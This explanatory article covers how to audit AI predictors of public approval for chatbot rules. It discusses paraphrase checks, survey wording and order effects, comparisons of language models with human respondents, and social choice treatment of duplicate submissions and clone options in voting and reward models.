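| "A chatbot should remember personal details by default" | Strength | Different proposal, and approval should usually fall |
| "A chatbot may store personal details unless the user objects" | Scope | Probably a different proposal, with an uncertain effect on approval |
| "Users must say so if they don't want a chatbot to remember personal details" | Duty bearer | Different proposal |

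Changing "may" to "should" in a question will probably lower agreement. Anybody who thinks that a chatbot should remember personal details presumably also thinks that it may, but many people who would allow it wouldn't recommend it. There can be exceptions, such as a person who rejects "may" because they want memory to be compulsory.

The "store" version is harder to judge. "Remember" suggests that the chatbot will use the details in later conversations, whereas "store" could also cover a company database with other uses, which might lower approval. But "unless the user objects" states a safeguard that "by default" only hints at, which might raise approval. The predicted 8-point fall could therefore be correct, too large or in the wrong direction, and only data from real people can show which.

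The last version turns users' choice into a duty. It also leaves out what the chatbot may do if users stay silent, although most readers would guess.

### How auditors check a paraphrase

A large audit may use thousands of paraphrases, so auditors usually automate part of the checking. The cheapest method is embedding similarity. Software converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is meant to represent its meaning. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

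cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A score of 1 means that they point in the same direction. The auditor keeps pairs that score above a threshold, often 0.80.

An entailment filter uses a model to estimate whether one sentence follows from another. The auditor has to run it in both directions. "Everyone may comment" implies that citizens may comment, but "Citizens may comment" doesn't imply that everyone may, so the pair should fail. Alternatively, the auditor can ask a language model or human raters whether two sentences mean the same thing.

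Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, combined several of these methods. They used GPT-4.1-mini to paraphrase questions and then to judge whether each paraphrase asked for exactly the same information as the original. They also used a separate model to check each pair for entailment in both directions. To validate the process, five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs, and their judgements agreed with the automatic ones in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

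This is good evidence about mathematical and factual questions, the kind all four datasets contained. The reviewers counted two questions as the same if swapping them wouldn't change the answer, which is fairly easy to judge with an answer key. The number of apples left in a basket doesn't depend on whether the question is formal or friendly. But a rule has no answer key, and its tone may affect how many people approve of it.

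The permitted edits also included switching between active and passive voice. This is harmless in most arithmetic problems, but changing "The company may share personal details" to "Personal details may be shared" removes the party doing the sharing. McKenzie and colleagues list the choice between active and passive voice among the ways speakers can leak information.

A few bad paraphrases distort measured instability more when the model is good. Faghih and colleagues measured how often a model's answer to the original question differed from its most common answer across the paraphrases. On grade-school maths problems, the answers differed for 3.1% of questions with GPT-4.1 and 13.7% with Llama-3 8B. When GPT-5 also had to approve each paraphrase, the figures fell to 2.0% and 13.1%. So faulty paraphrases may have caused about a third of GPT-4.1's apparent instability but very little of Llama-3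 8B's.

Similarity scores can miss differences that matter. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert et al., 2026) tested whether language models that grade text give the same grades when the instructions are reworded. Its pairs of instructions had an average embedding similarity of 0.93, above the 0.80 threshold. One instruction was "Is the response understandable?", and its paraphrase used the words "clear and easy to comprehend". But a dense legal notice can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a grader that answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second may be right both times.

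Human raters gave the pairs an average of 76 out of 100 for requiring the same task, which leaves room for real differences. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge they didn't test for formal entailment. They tested five models, including GPT-4o, Kimi-K2.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, and found almost no relationship between the similarity of two instructions and how well the resulting grades agreed (a correlation of −0.11). But nearly all the similarities were between 0.92 and 0.95, a narrow range that makes any relationship hard to detect. Some of the instability they report is probably real, but the "understandable" pair shows why an auditor shouldn't count every disagreement as a fault.

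A paraphrase can also preserve a sentence's meaning but no longer fit the question being asked. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) introduced ParaEval, which scores multiple-choice tests using several phrasings of each answer. One question asked which two terms describe weather. The software changed the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" to "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". Both human annotators objected that the question had asked for two terms, which the paraphrase no longer provided. This is one case from a check of only 20 paraphrases per language by the paper's own authors, so we can't infer much from it about how often the problem occurs. Still, it suggests that raters should see the whole prompt. If a consultation asks which permissions a chatbot should have, a rule about what users must do isn't a suitable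 answer, however similar it sounds.

A filter's reliability may also depend on the language. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) filtered paraphrases of 300 sentences at a similarity threshold of 0.80, then asked native speakers whether each one kept its meaning and sounded natural. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases unchanged, 91% of the Russian ones and 71% of the Serbian ones. Most corrections changed only one to three words, and some were made for naturalness, not meaning. Still, an auditor who validates paraphrases in English and then translates them for an international consultation may introduce errors that the English check can't catch.

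### What a split-sample test on people can show

When raters disagree about a pair of wordings, an auditor can run a split-sample test on the public, randomly assigning half of the participants to each wording. Suppose 58% of 1,000 people approve of the original rule and 50% of another 1,000 approve of the "store" version. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 4 to 12 points. Because participants were assigned at random, the wording almost certainly caused the difference.

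The test doesn't show how it did so. Participants may have thought that "store" permits more than "remember", which would be a difference in meaning. They may have inferred that a company that writes "store" plans to use the data for something else. Or they may simply have disliked the word, which many researchers would call bias. Any of these could produce the 8-point gap. Finding no gap would also be ambiguous, because some people may find the new wording more reassuring and others less, and the two effects could cancel out.

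The auditor can ask participants what they think each rule allows, such as whether the company could share the details with advertisers. If people give different answers for the two wordings, they are probably judging different proposals. The auditor can also add the same list of permitted uses to both versions and check whether the gap disappears, much as the framing effect did when Kühberger completed the description of the disease programme.

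Researchers can also measure inferences directly. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 597 US adults a report that girls and boys perform equally well at maths. Half read that girls do as well as boys, and half read that boys do as well as girls. The first wording treats boys as the standard, and more of its readers said that boys were naturally better. Among participants who didn't cite the comparison as influencing them, 77% said this after reading the first wording and 35% after reading the second. Among those who did cite it, the figures were 51% and 29%.

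In a separate test, participants inferred a journalist's beliefs from similar sentences about invented groups. Those who had said that the group used as the standard was better at maths got 80% of these questions right, and the others got 70%. This suggests that inference contributes to the effect, although the 10-point gap leaves much unexplained. Readers can also correctly infer what a writer believes when the belief is false, and Holmes and colleagues found signs that some people notice the implied message and reject it.

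Another approach is to show people both wordings and let them reconsider. Kahneman came to favour this standard, which lets the decision-maker judge whether the difference between two descriptions justifies different choices. He and Tversky believed that people who notice their inconsistency wish to remove it, and Bermúdez writes that participants in the classic experiments typically back-pedal. The evidence is mixed. McKenzie and colleagues asked people to rate the fattiness of beef described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat", and 45% gave different ratings. After the researchers put the descriptions side by side and explained that only the wording differed, just 15% of participants changed a rating. In two earlier experiments on the disease problem, Frisch found that 69% and 47% of those who had shown a framing effect said the two versions should be treated the same.

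People who keep both answers may have a good reason, or they may be reluctant to admit a mistake. People who change their answers are easier for an auditor to interpret, because their first response to at least one wording wasn't their considered view. A predictor that reproduces that response may forecast a survey correctly and still misstate what they would approve of on reflection.

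## Should a predictor copy people's wording and order effects?

Survey respondents sometimes answer differently when a researcher rewords a question or reverses the answer options, even though the proposal stays the same. Whether a preference predictor should do so too depends on its target quantity. Let S(w) be the share of a group that would approve of a rule in a survey that presents it in form w, which covers the wording, the order of the options and any earlier questions. Let C be the share that would approve after careful thought. If forms w and w′ propose the same thing, the predictor f should satisfy one of these relations:

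Survey forecast: f(w′) − f(w) ≈ S(w′) − S(w)

Considered view: f(w′) − f(w) ≈ 0

A company predicting a published poll needs a survey forecast, while one choosing rules that people would endorse on reflection needs their considered view.

Researchers who simulate surveys tend to want models to reproduce human wording and order effects. Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, argue that a perfectly consistent model can simulate people's answers poorly. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, remark that insensitivity to such effects may suit a simulation of a "bias-resistant" user, but not one of people in general.

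Even a company that only cares about considered views can't ignore wording and order effects, because it will probably check its predictor against surveys. Suppose a survey always lists "approve" first, which adds 4 points to approval. A predictor that estimates the considered view exactly will look 4 points too low.

### How wording and order affect people

In an experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked half of an American sample whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy and the other half whether it should "forbid" them. Frankovic reports in *Forbid Or Allow?* that 75% would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them. Researchers call this the forbid/allow asymmetry. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022) report in *Lack of Replication or Generalization?* that it appeared again in 36 replications across ten countries and seven languages.

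Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, asked whether the verb affects the attitude itself or only how people turn it into an answer. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* supports the second explanation and concludes that both questions are equally valid. For example, if support for permitting something could run from 0 to 10, people might say "yes, allow" only if their support is above 6, and "yes, forbid" only if it is below 4. Those in between would say "no" to both, and in Rugg's poll they would make up the 21-point gap.

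On this account, changing the verb should not affect predicted support on the 0-to-10 scale, but it should shift predicted yes-or-no answers by 21 points. A company that wants a considered yes or no first has to decide how to count people who would neither endorse a practice nor ban it.

Agreement bias is a tendency to agree with whatever statement a survey presents. In an invented example, 60% of one sample might agree that chatbots should remember personal details by default, while 55% of a similar sample agree that they should forget them by default. This bias can't explain Rugg's result, because it would lead people to say "yes" to both "allow" and "forbid". His respondents said "yes" less often than they would have if the two sets of answers had mirrored each other.

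The order of the answer options also matters. People tend to favour options near the top of the list when they read it on paper or a screen (primacy), and the last ones when an interviewer reads it aloud (recency). Earlier questions can have much larger effects. In 1948, 37% of Americans said the United States should admit communist news reporters. The figure was 73% among people who had first answered whether a communist country should admit American reporters, presumably because they wanted to be even-handed.

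An auditor can't assume that a textbook effect will appear for every question or population. Frankovic describes double-digit differences between "forbid" and "allow" as the exception. In 1989, for example, the difference was only one point, with 34% of Americans saying they would forbid a speech by an "admitted communist" and 35% saying they would not allow it. The question about reporters produced a significant order effect in only 36% of later samples, although the effect was clear when researchers combined the samples.

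Silber and colleagues studied a third wording effect, first found in the United States in 1974. When a question asked whether an opponent of religion should be "allowed to speak", 65.8% said yes, and when it asked about being "allowed the freedom to speak", 71.7% did. They repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in eleven countries. The effect appeared in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six. The researchers attribute this difference to how much each culture values freedom. A predictor that applied the American effect to Danes would therefore be wrong. To check a survey forecast, an auditor needs a human reference, meaning data on how real people's answers differ under the same change. These data should come from the population being forecast.

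### How often people agree with themselves

Chidichimo and colleagues compared nine language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Llama 4 Scout, with human references from 20 sources. Nearly all the models had reasoning switched off. All four authors work for Artificial Societies, the company that funded the benchmark, though many of the results reflect poorly on simulated respondents.

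One test used yes-or-no questions about values, with four paraphrases for each of 27 topics. People gave the same answer to the original and the paraphrase about 85% of the time. Llama 4 Scout did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight models did so 100% of the time.

Before looking at the models' answers, the researchers excluded 19 of the 108 pairs because the paraphrase changed the scope or strength of the question. But they chose these exclusions using a fixed list of words and didn't ask people whether the remaining 89 pairs were equivalent. Some of the human disagreement may therefore still reflect real differences in meaning.

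The rest may have little to do with wording. If people gave the wrong answer by mistake 8% of the time, they would contradict themselves on about 15% of pairs even if wording had no effect. Such mistakes aren't part of anyone's considered view, but they do affect survey results and don't simply cancel out. If 80% of people really approve of a rule, an 8% error rate in both directions lowers measured approval to about 75%.

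The models' perfect score is also less surprising because each model received all five versions of a question together and returned its answers in a single list, which made them easy to match. A predictor that sees one version per prompt might be less consistent.

Another test used personality questions that appeared twice in the same questionnaire with identical wording. People repeated their answer about 73% of the time, which is lower than 85% partly because the questions had five options instead of two. The models ranged from 54% for Qwen3.8-27B to 99% for Gemma 4 31B, and seven of the nine repeated their answers more often than people did.

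A model can repeat its answers reliably and still contradict itself. Llama 4 Scout gave the same answer to duplicate questions about 93% of the time, but it agreed with both of two opposite statements, or rejected both, about 21% of the time. People did this about 8% of the time. An auditor who only repeated questions would have rated Scout as more consistent than people.

People can also be inconsistent in ways that few would defend on reflection. In one experiment, participants said how strongly they would believe a claim if 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of scientists agreed with it. About 48% said at some point that they would believe the claim less as the consensus grew, but none of the models did. A survey forecast should include these reversals, but there is good reason to leave them out when predicting people's considered views.

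### Do models react to the same edits as people?

Tjuatja and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 2,578 pairs of original and edited questions and nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation. Some edits, such as reversing the options or adding "Wouldn't you agree", were kinds that sway people. Others were typing errors and scrambled letters, which people generally ignore. For each model and type of edit, they sampled 50 answers to each version of a question and tested whether the average change differed from zero.

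No model matched the human pattern for all five biases, and every model reacted significantly to at least some of the typing errors. Models trained on human feedback reacted less than their base versions to the edits that sway people, but more to the typing errors. A model that reproduced human opinions well didn't necessarily reproduce human biases.

Nobody had asked people both versions of that study's questions, so its human baseline was only the direction of the effect found in earlier research. Some question pairs also differed in more ways than intended. In the forbid/allow set, one question asked whether voting is a privilege that can be limited and its counterpart asked whether it is a fundamental right that should not be forbidden, so someone could reasonably answer "no" to both.

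In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) tested nine models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3.3-70B, on 62 questions from the World Values Survey, using ten kinds of perturbation. They asked every version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. All nine models favoured the last answer option. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.1-8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it came last instead of first.

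Larger models were more stable. The share of cases in which an edit left the spread of answers exactly the same was often over half for Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with under 5% for Llama-3.2-1B. But all the models were still sensitive to paraphrasing, and combining a paraphrase with reversed options usually changed the answers most.

The title calls these biases human-like, but that depends on how the survey is conducted. People surveyed by telephone tend to favour the last option, whereas people who read the questions themselves tend to favour the first. A predictor that favours the last option would therefore shift its forecast of an online poll in the wrong direction.

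The size of the shift matters too. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the scale shifted the average answers of models based on Phi-3-mini by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and notes that order effects among people are generally modest. Chidichimo and colleagues could compare models with people directly because the 2024 American National Election Studies survey had randomly reversed the options for a question about attention to politics. The table shows how reversal changed the share choosing the option originally listed first.

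| | Shift in points | Difference from the human shift |
|---|---|---|
| People | −4.4 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.3 | +4.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +0.5 | +4.9 |
| Mistral Small | −10.6 | −6.2 |

Llama 4 Scout scores perfectly on invariance, and Mistral Small does by far the worst. As survey forecasts, all four models are off by 4 to 6 points, and only Mistral Small shows a clear primacy effect like the human one. However, the size of the human effect is uncertain. The comparison split 1,630 people between the two orders, so if about a quarter of them chose that category, the margin of error is about 4 points and the real shift could be anywhere from close to zero to almost 9 points.

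Models differ in the direction and size of their agreement bias, so an auditor can't correct all predictors by subtracting the same amount. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no". It also cites a 2025 study by Braun in which models leaned towards "no" in English, the opposite of the human tendency. In the Lithuanian workplace data from *Plausible but Not Valid*, 29 of 37 models agreed more than the real employees did. Across all 37, the average was 0.24 standard deviations above the employees, with a range from 0.54 below for Claude Sonnet 5 to 1.26 above for Nova 2 Lite.

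An order effect can also distort differences between groups. In *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), reversing the order of the options changed one model's predicted gap between age groups from 0.50 to −1.67. The paper treats this result as a diagnostic check, not a precise estimate, but the change shows why an auditor should test group labels under more than one order.

### A test of question order

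People's answers can depend on the previous question, so some researchers have looked for a pattern in how the answers change. In a 1997 poll, Gallup asked half of the respondents whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and then whether Al Gore was. It asked the other half about Gore first.

| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton honest | 50% | 57% |
| Gore honest | 68% | 60% |

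The order changed both ratings, but the share of people who gave the two politicians different answers was almost the same, at 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. The QQ equality (for "quantum question", because it comes from a model that borrows the mathematics of quantum theory) states that these shares should be equal:

q = P_AB(answers differ) − P_BA(answers differ) = 0

Here P_AB is the probability when question A comes first, and P_BA the probability when B does. The equality can still hold if a change of order turns many people from "no" on both questions to "yes" on both, as long as the number who give mixed answers stays the same. It holds approximately across 72 human datasets, so it is a tempting test for simulated respondents.

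Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, showed that passing the test wouldn't prove much. Suppose a share r of people repeat their first answer and everyone else answers the second question independently. If p_A and p_B are the shares who say "yes" when each question comes first, then in either order:

P(answers differ) = (1 − r)[p_A(1 − p_B) + p_B(1 − p_A)]

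So q is exactly zero, without any quantum theory. If r is 40%, this model predicts 61% for Gore after Clinton and 57% for Clinton after Gore, very close to the real poll. But it also predicts that 30% of people would answer the two questions differently, well above the real 22%. A simulation can therefore satisfy the equality and get the size of the order effects about right, but still be wrong about how individuals answer.

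Kang tried the test on Qwen3-4B, a small model, with 18 pairs of questions, and 13 pairs violated the equality. Of the five that satisfied it, one had order effects of about 39 points on each question and another had almost none, so the test accepts both a predictor that is very sensitive to question order and one that is unaffected by it.

The violations aren't very informative either. For 17 of the 18 pairs, the model put over 99% of its probability on a single answer in most of the measurements, so its answers hardly resembled the spread of opinion in a population. Telling it to answer as a survey respondent didn't fix this. Swapping which option was labeled A and which B also changed the verdict for four of the 13 pairs that used those labels. An auditor should therefore check for near-certain answers and label effects before using the equality.

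### When simulated people change their minds

People don't always repeat their answers in a later survey. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports on 2,058 people who answered the same 49 questions twice, about four weeks apart. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.61 after subtracting each question's average. Some had probably changed their minds, while others may have been careless or unsure.

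Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, tested whether simulated people change their answers about as often as real ones. They used an American survey on subjects such as taxes and climate change, which most participants took again ten days later. Real participants moved from one side of the scale's midpoint to the other in 8.1% of cases. With Qwen3.8-27B, simulated people did so in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, depending on which existing method was used to create them. A company that ran such a simulation twice might wrongly conclude that many people had changed their minds.

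Part of the problem comes from a common fix for stereotyping. Simulated Democrats and Republicans follow their party too closely, so researchers often raise the temperature or tell the model that people hold mixed views. This weakens the link between opinions on different issues, but largely by making each simulated person's answers more random. A real person who disagrees with their party on taxes will usually still disagree ten days later.

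Bang and colleagues instead give each simulated person stable differences:

1. They randomly assign a level of political engagement, a set of personal values and some issues on which the person departs from their party. Less engaged people depart from it more often.
2. They describe these traits in the prompt and read the model's probability for each answer.
3. They sharpen the probabilities, so that the person usually gives the same answer again.
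4. They adjust the results to match real totals for the whole population and, in most tests, for each party.

Sharpening raises each probability p to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Bang and colleagues set τ to 0.15. If the model gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40%, sharpening changes these to about 94% and 6%. The chance that two independent answers match then rises from 52% to 88%.

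With Qwen, simulated people now switched sides in 7.4% of cases, close to the human 8.1%. But the same settings made Gemma-4-26B far too stable, and its simulated people switched in only 0.4% of cases. Even without the new method, most kinds of simulated people built on Gemma switched less often than real people. This fits the benchmark's results for duplicate questions, where Qwen3.8-27B gave the same answer again less often than people did, while a larger Gemma 4 model almost always gave the same answer. These results therefore don't support a general claim that language models are too consistent or too erratic.

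Bang and colleagues also tested framing, with an experiment in which participants read a news-style message about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus and then rated government spending in five areas. On average, a message moved people's ratings of the related area by 0.10 standard deviations. In Qwen's predictions, the shift was 0.64 when the model had only a demographic and political profile of each person. The new method reduced this to between 0.39 and 0.48, still about four times the human effect.

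Qwen predicted the pattern of effects much better than their size. Across all combinations of message and spending area, its original effects correlated at 0.85 with the human ones. Qwen could therefore help a company work out which message will have the most influence, but it would greatly exaggerate that influence. The messages contained arguments and information, so a considered view might reasonably shift a little after reading them, but neither target justifies a shift six times as large as the one among real people.

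### Predicting answers to new questions

In these comparisons, the human results were often already public, so a model may have seen them in training. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by registering its predictions before the survey took place. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the profiles of 1,271 people who had taken the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey and their answers to 258 questions. The model then predicted how these people would answer 22 questions planned for 2026, and the researchers compared its predictions with the answers of 1,161 real respondents.

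GPT-4.1 ranked the questions fairly well by their average answer (rank correlation 0.71) and was good at predicting which ones would divide city from county residents (0.88). It was much worse at ranking questions by how much people's answers varied (0.31), and simulated answers varied less than real ones overall. Splitting the real respondents into random halves gave rank correlations of 0.98 for the averages and 0.92 for the variation, so sampling noise explains little of the shortfall on either measure.

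This is encouraging for a company that wants to choose which questions are worth asking. It is much weaker evidence that GPT-4.1 can help choose between two wordings of one question, because the study didn't test alternative wordings. The median error in the predicted averages was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could easily hide a wording effect of 4 or 5 points unless the model made nearly the same error with both wordings.

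### What invariance and sensitivity mean for each target

In the invented chatbot example, predicted approval fell from 58% to 52% when "disapprove" came before "approve". Suppose a split-sample test with thousands of people finds that real approval falls by 4 points (also an invented figure). The predictor's 6-point drop is then in the right direction for a survey forecast, but 2 points too large. If the goal is instead to estimate people's considered view, the whole drop is an artifact, and so is the 4-point drop that a predictor would show if it copied the human effect perfectly.

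| Predictor's response to the reversal | If the target is a survey result | If the target is a considered view |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | Under-sensitive by 4 points | Correct |
| Falls by 4 points | Correct | Artifact of 4 points |
| Falls by 20 points | Exaggerates the effect fivefold | Artifact of 20 points |
| Rises by 4 points | Wrong direction, off by 8 points | Artifact of 4 points |

A very large shift is a fault under either target unless people shift that much too. Perfect invariance is harder to interpret. It is a fault in a survey forecast if real respondents react to the edit, but desirable in an estimate of considered views. A predictor may also be invariant because it gives every version the same near-certain answer, as Qwen3-4B often did, so the auditor should also try an edit that ought to change the prediction, such as adding "not" to the rule.

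If a predictor of considered views reacts to the order of the options, the company can run both orders and average the predictions, which here gives 55%. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* similarly reversed the scale for half of its samples. Averaging makes sense for order because neither order is more correct than the other, but it removes the bias completely only if the two orders shift the prediction by equal amounts in opposite directions.

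Averaging is harder to justify for "allow" and "forbid". Rugg's results imply that, among Americans with an opinion, 25% would allow speeches against democracy and 46% would not forbid them. The average is about 36%, but we have no particular reason to think that 36% would permit the speeches after careful thought.

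## What does social choice theory say about copies?

In the invented chatbot example, adding ten identical copies of one submission against the rule lowered predicted approval from 58% to 47%. A simple headcount would have fallen by almost the same amount. If about 23 of the original 40 submissions (58%) favoured the rule, ten more opponents would make that 23 out of 50, or 46%. The copies therefore affected the prediction roughly as much as ten more opponents would have affected a headcount. Whether that was correct depends on where the copies came from and what the prediction is meant to estimate.

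### Four kinds of duplicate

"Duplicate" can mean at least four things in a consultation. Two people may hold the same view and even send the same text. One person may submit twice under their own name. One person may pose as several people, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Or the list of rules under consideration may contain two that are nearly identical. The table shows how each should affect three kinds of output.

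| Duplicate | Predicted approval of one fixed participant | Predicted share of the group | Selected slate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another real person with the same view | No change | Moves towards that view | May give the view more space |
| A second submission by the same person | No change | No change | No change |
| Submissions under false names | No change | No change | No change |
| A near-identical option | Nearly the same for both versions, no change for other options | Nearly the same for both versions, no change for other options | Same views represented, in either wording |

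A participant's approval of a statement doesn't depend on how many other people made submissions. Boehmer and colleagues build this into their definition of the discriminative query, which takes only one person and one statement as input. A predictor whose prompt contains everyone's submissions doesn't guarantee this independence. An auditor can test it by adding copies of other people's texts to the prompt and checking that the prediction for a fixed participant doesn't change. A new participant's text might legitimately improve a prediction about someone who has written very little, because it shows what similar people think, but a copy adds no such information.

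How ten more real opponents affect the group's share depends on which group the company means. If it means the people who took part in the consultation, the ten lower that share. But the company in the example wants the share among all Americans aged 18 to 29. Ten letters can't change that share, only the estimate of it, and ten people chosen at random are much better evidence about young Americans than ten who answered the same campaign email.

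*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) makes a related distinction between the number of reports and the number of independent sources behind them. In its simulation, many reports pass on evidence from a single source. When a method counts these copies as independent evidence, its probability estimates get rapidly worse as the number of reports grows. The simulation assumes this dependence, so it isn't evidence about how real AI agents behave.

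### Duplicate options and split votes

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) gives an example of how a duplicate option can change the result under plurality voting, in which the option with the most first choices wins. A group is choosing between a Chinese and an Indian restaurant, and 52% prefer the Chinese one. Then someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Its supporters split evenly, with 26% for each floor, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%.

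In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman proposed a condition, independence of clones, that rules out such results. Options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. A voting rule satisfies the condition if removing one clone never changes whether one of the clones wins or, if none does, which other option wins.

*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the condition with 12 voters. Suppose A1 and A2 are two wordings of the same rule, and B and C are different rules.

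| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A1, A2, B, C |
| 2 | A2, A1, B, C |
| 4 | B, C, A2, A1 |
| 3 | C, A2, A1, B |

Under plurality voting, B wins with four first choices. If nobody had proposed A2, A1 would have won with five. Instant-runoff voting avoids this problem by repeatedly eliminating the option with the fewest first choices and passing those votes to each voter's next choice. Here it eliminates A2 and then C, and A1 beats B by 8 to 4, just as it would have without A2.

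The condition doesn't determine which clone should win. Nine of the 12 voters prefer A2 to A1, yet instant-runoff voting chooses A1. A company that cares about the exact wording may therefore want a stronger condition called composition consistency. It requires the rule to choose the best set of clones and then the best option within that set.

Independence of clones applies only to copied options. Instant-runoff voting satisfies it, but if somebody added five copies of one B supporter's ballot to the example, B would win by 9 to 8. Such a rule protects a company against duplicate proposals but not against false identities.

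### Why reward models react to near-duplicates

According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), language models tend to produce near-duplicates, giving a few basic answers in many different phrasings. The number of versions of each answer therefore depends as much on how developers sampled and filtered the text as on what people prefer. Developers can often find and merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to deal with.

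Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, examined how near-duplicates affect a reward model, which scores a chatbot's possible answers. To build one, developers show people pairs of answers, record which they prefer, and look for scores that explain these choices. If r(x) is the score of answer x, the model assumes that people prefer x to y with probability:

P(x ≻ y) = e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y))

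The standard method chooses the scores that minimise:

L(r) = −Σ p(x ≻ y) log P(x ≻ y) + (λ/2) Σ r(x)²

Here p(x ≻ y) is the share of comparisons between x and y that x won. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the scores from becoming extreme.

This method ranks answers by their average win rate against all the answers in the dataset. That makes it very similar to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for its position in every ranking. The Borda count isn't independent of clones, because copying an option gives all the others an extra comparison with it.

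Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard method has the same weakness, using three answers and three types of people. In their example, 40% prefer a to b to c, 30% prefer c to a to b, and 30% prefer b to c to a. People's choices are slightly random, which produces these win rates:

| Answer | Against a | Against b | Against c | Average | Average after copying c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
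| a | 50% | 64% | 45% | 53.0% | 51.0% |
| b | 36% | 50% | 64% | 50.0% | 53.5% |
| c | 55% | 36% | 50% | 47.0% | 47.8% |

At first, answer a has the highest average. When a copy of c is added, b overtakes a, although nobody has changed their mind, because b usually beats c and that win now counts twice. The lead is small, but Halpern and colleagues warn that training can magnify small gaps. If developers push a chatbot strongly towards high-scoring answers, a slight difference in score can greatly change how often it gives each one.

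The remedy is to give each answer a weight, w. Procaccia and colleagues represent answers as points in a space, for example by using embeddings. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. Answers in a crowded area get low weights, and all the weights add up to 1. The new method then minimises:

L_w(r) = −Σ w(x) w(y) p(x ≻ y) log P(x ≻ y) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)²

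Suppose a, b and c each have a weight of 1/3. If an exact copy of c is added, the two versions share c's weight and get 1/6 each. The weighted win rate of a is then (50 + 64)/3 + (45 + 45)/6 = 53%, the same as before the copy was added, and a wins again.

Near-copies can split the weight very unevenly. In one of the paper's illustrations, three answers at the corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a close neighbour to one of the 0.375 answers leaves the original with 0.025 and gives the new answer about 0.395. This hardly affects the other answers, because the two neighbours win and lose nearly the same comparisons and their combined weight rises only to 0.42. Procaccia and colleagues prove that every existing score changes by as little as desired if the new answer is close enough to an old one.

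The proof assumes that the data show the true win rate for every pair, and that people value two answers similarly if the answers are close together in the space. The second assumption is reasonable when an edit replaces an adjective with a synonym, but much riskier when the edit adds the word "not", because the method may then make two opposite rules share one weight.

Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of people, who differed in how much they wanted to read about food, art and romance. With the standard method, adding near-duplicates changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art. With the weighted method, the average scores barely changed. This is one artificial case without human judges, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show how often near-duplicates cause problems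 in practice.

### When options are almost clones

Two options are not clones in Tideman's sense if even one voter ranks another option between them. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) therefore measures how close two options come to being clones. Its first measure, α, is the share of voters who rank something between them, and its second, β, is the average number of options that voters rank between them. If one voter in ten puts the pair at opposite ends of a list of 100 and the rest rank them next to each other, α is 0.1 but β is 9.8.

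Unfortunately, the guarantee for perfect clones doesn't extend to near-clones. Delemazure proves this with a small election, shown here with 101 voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 50 | A, B, C |
| 50 | C, B, A |
| 1 | A, C, B |

All the voters rank B and C next to each other, and all but one do the same with A and B. If near-clones worked like perfect clones, removing a winner would make its clone win. But if A wins and we remove it, C beats B by 51 to 50. If B wins and we remove it, A beats C by the same margin. If C wins and we remove it, A beats B. So any voting rule that follows the majority when only two options are left violates the condition, whichever option wins. We can make α as small as we like by adding more voters to the two large blocs, but the violation remains.

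A weaker condition requires only that we can safely remove at least one of the two near-clones. With four or more options, instant-runoff voting, Ranked Pairs and Schulze all fail even this condition, although all three are independent of perfect clones. With three options and no ties, instant-runoff voting satisfies it as long as no more than a third of voters separate the near-clones.

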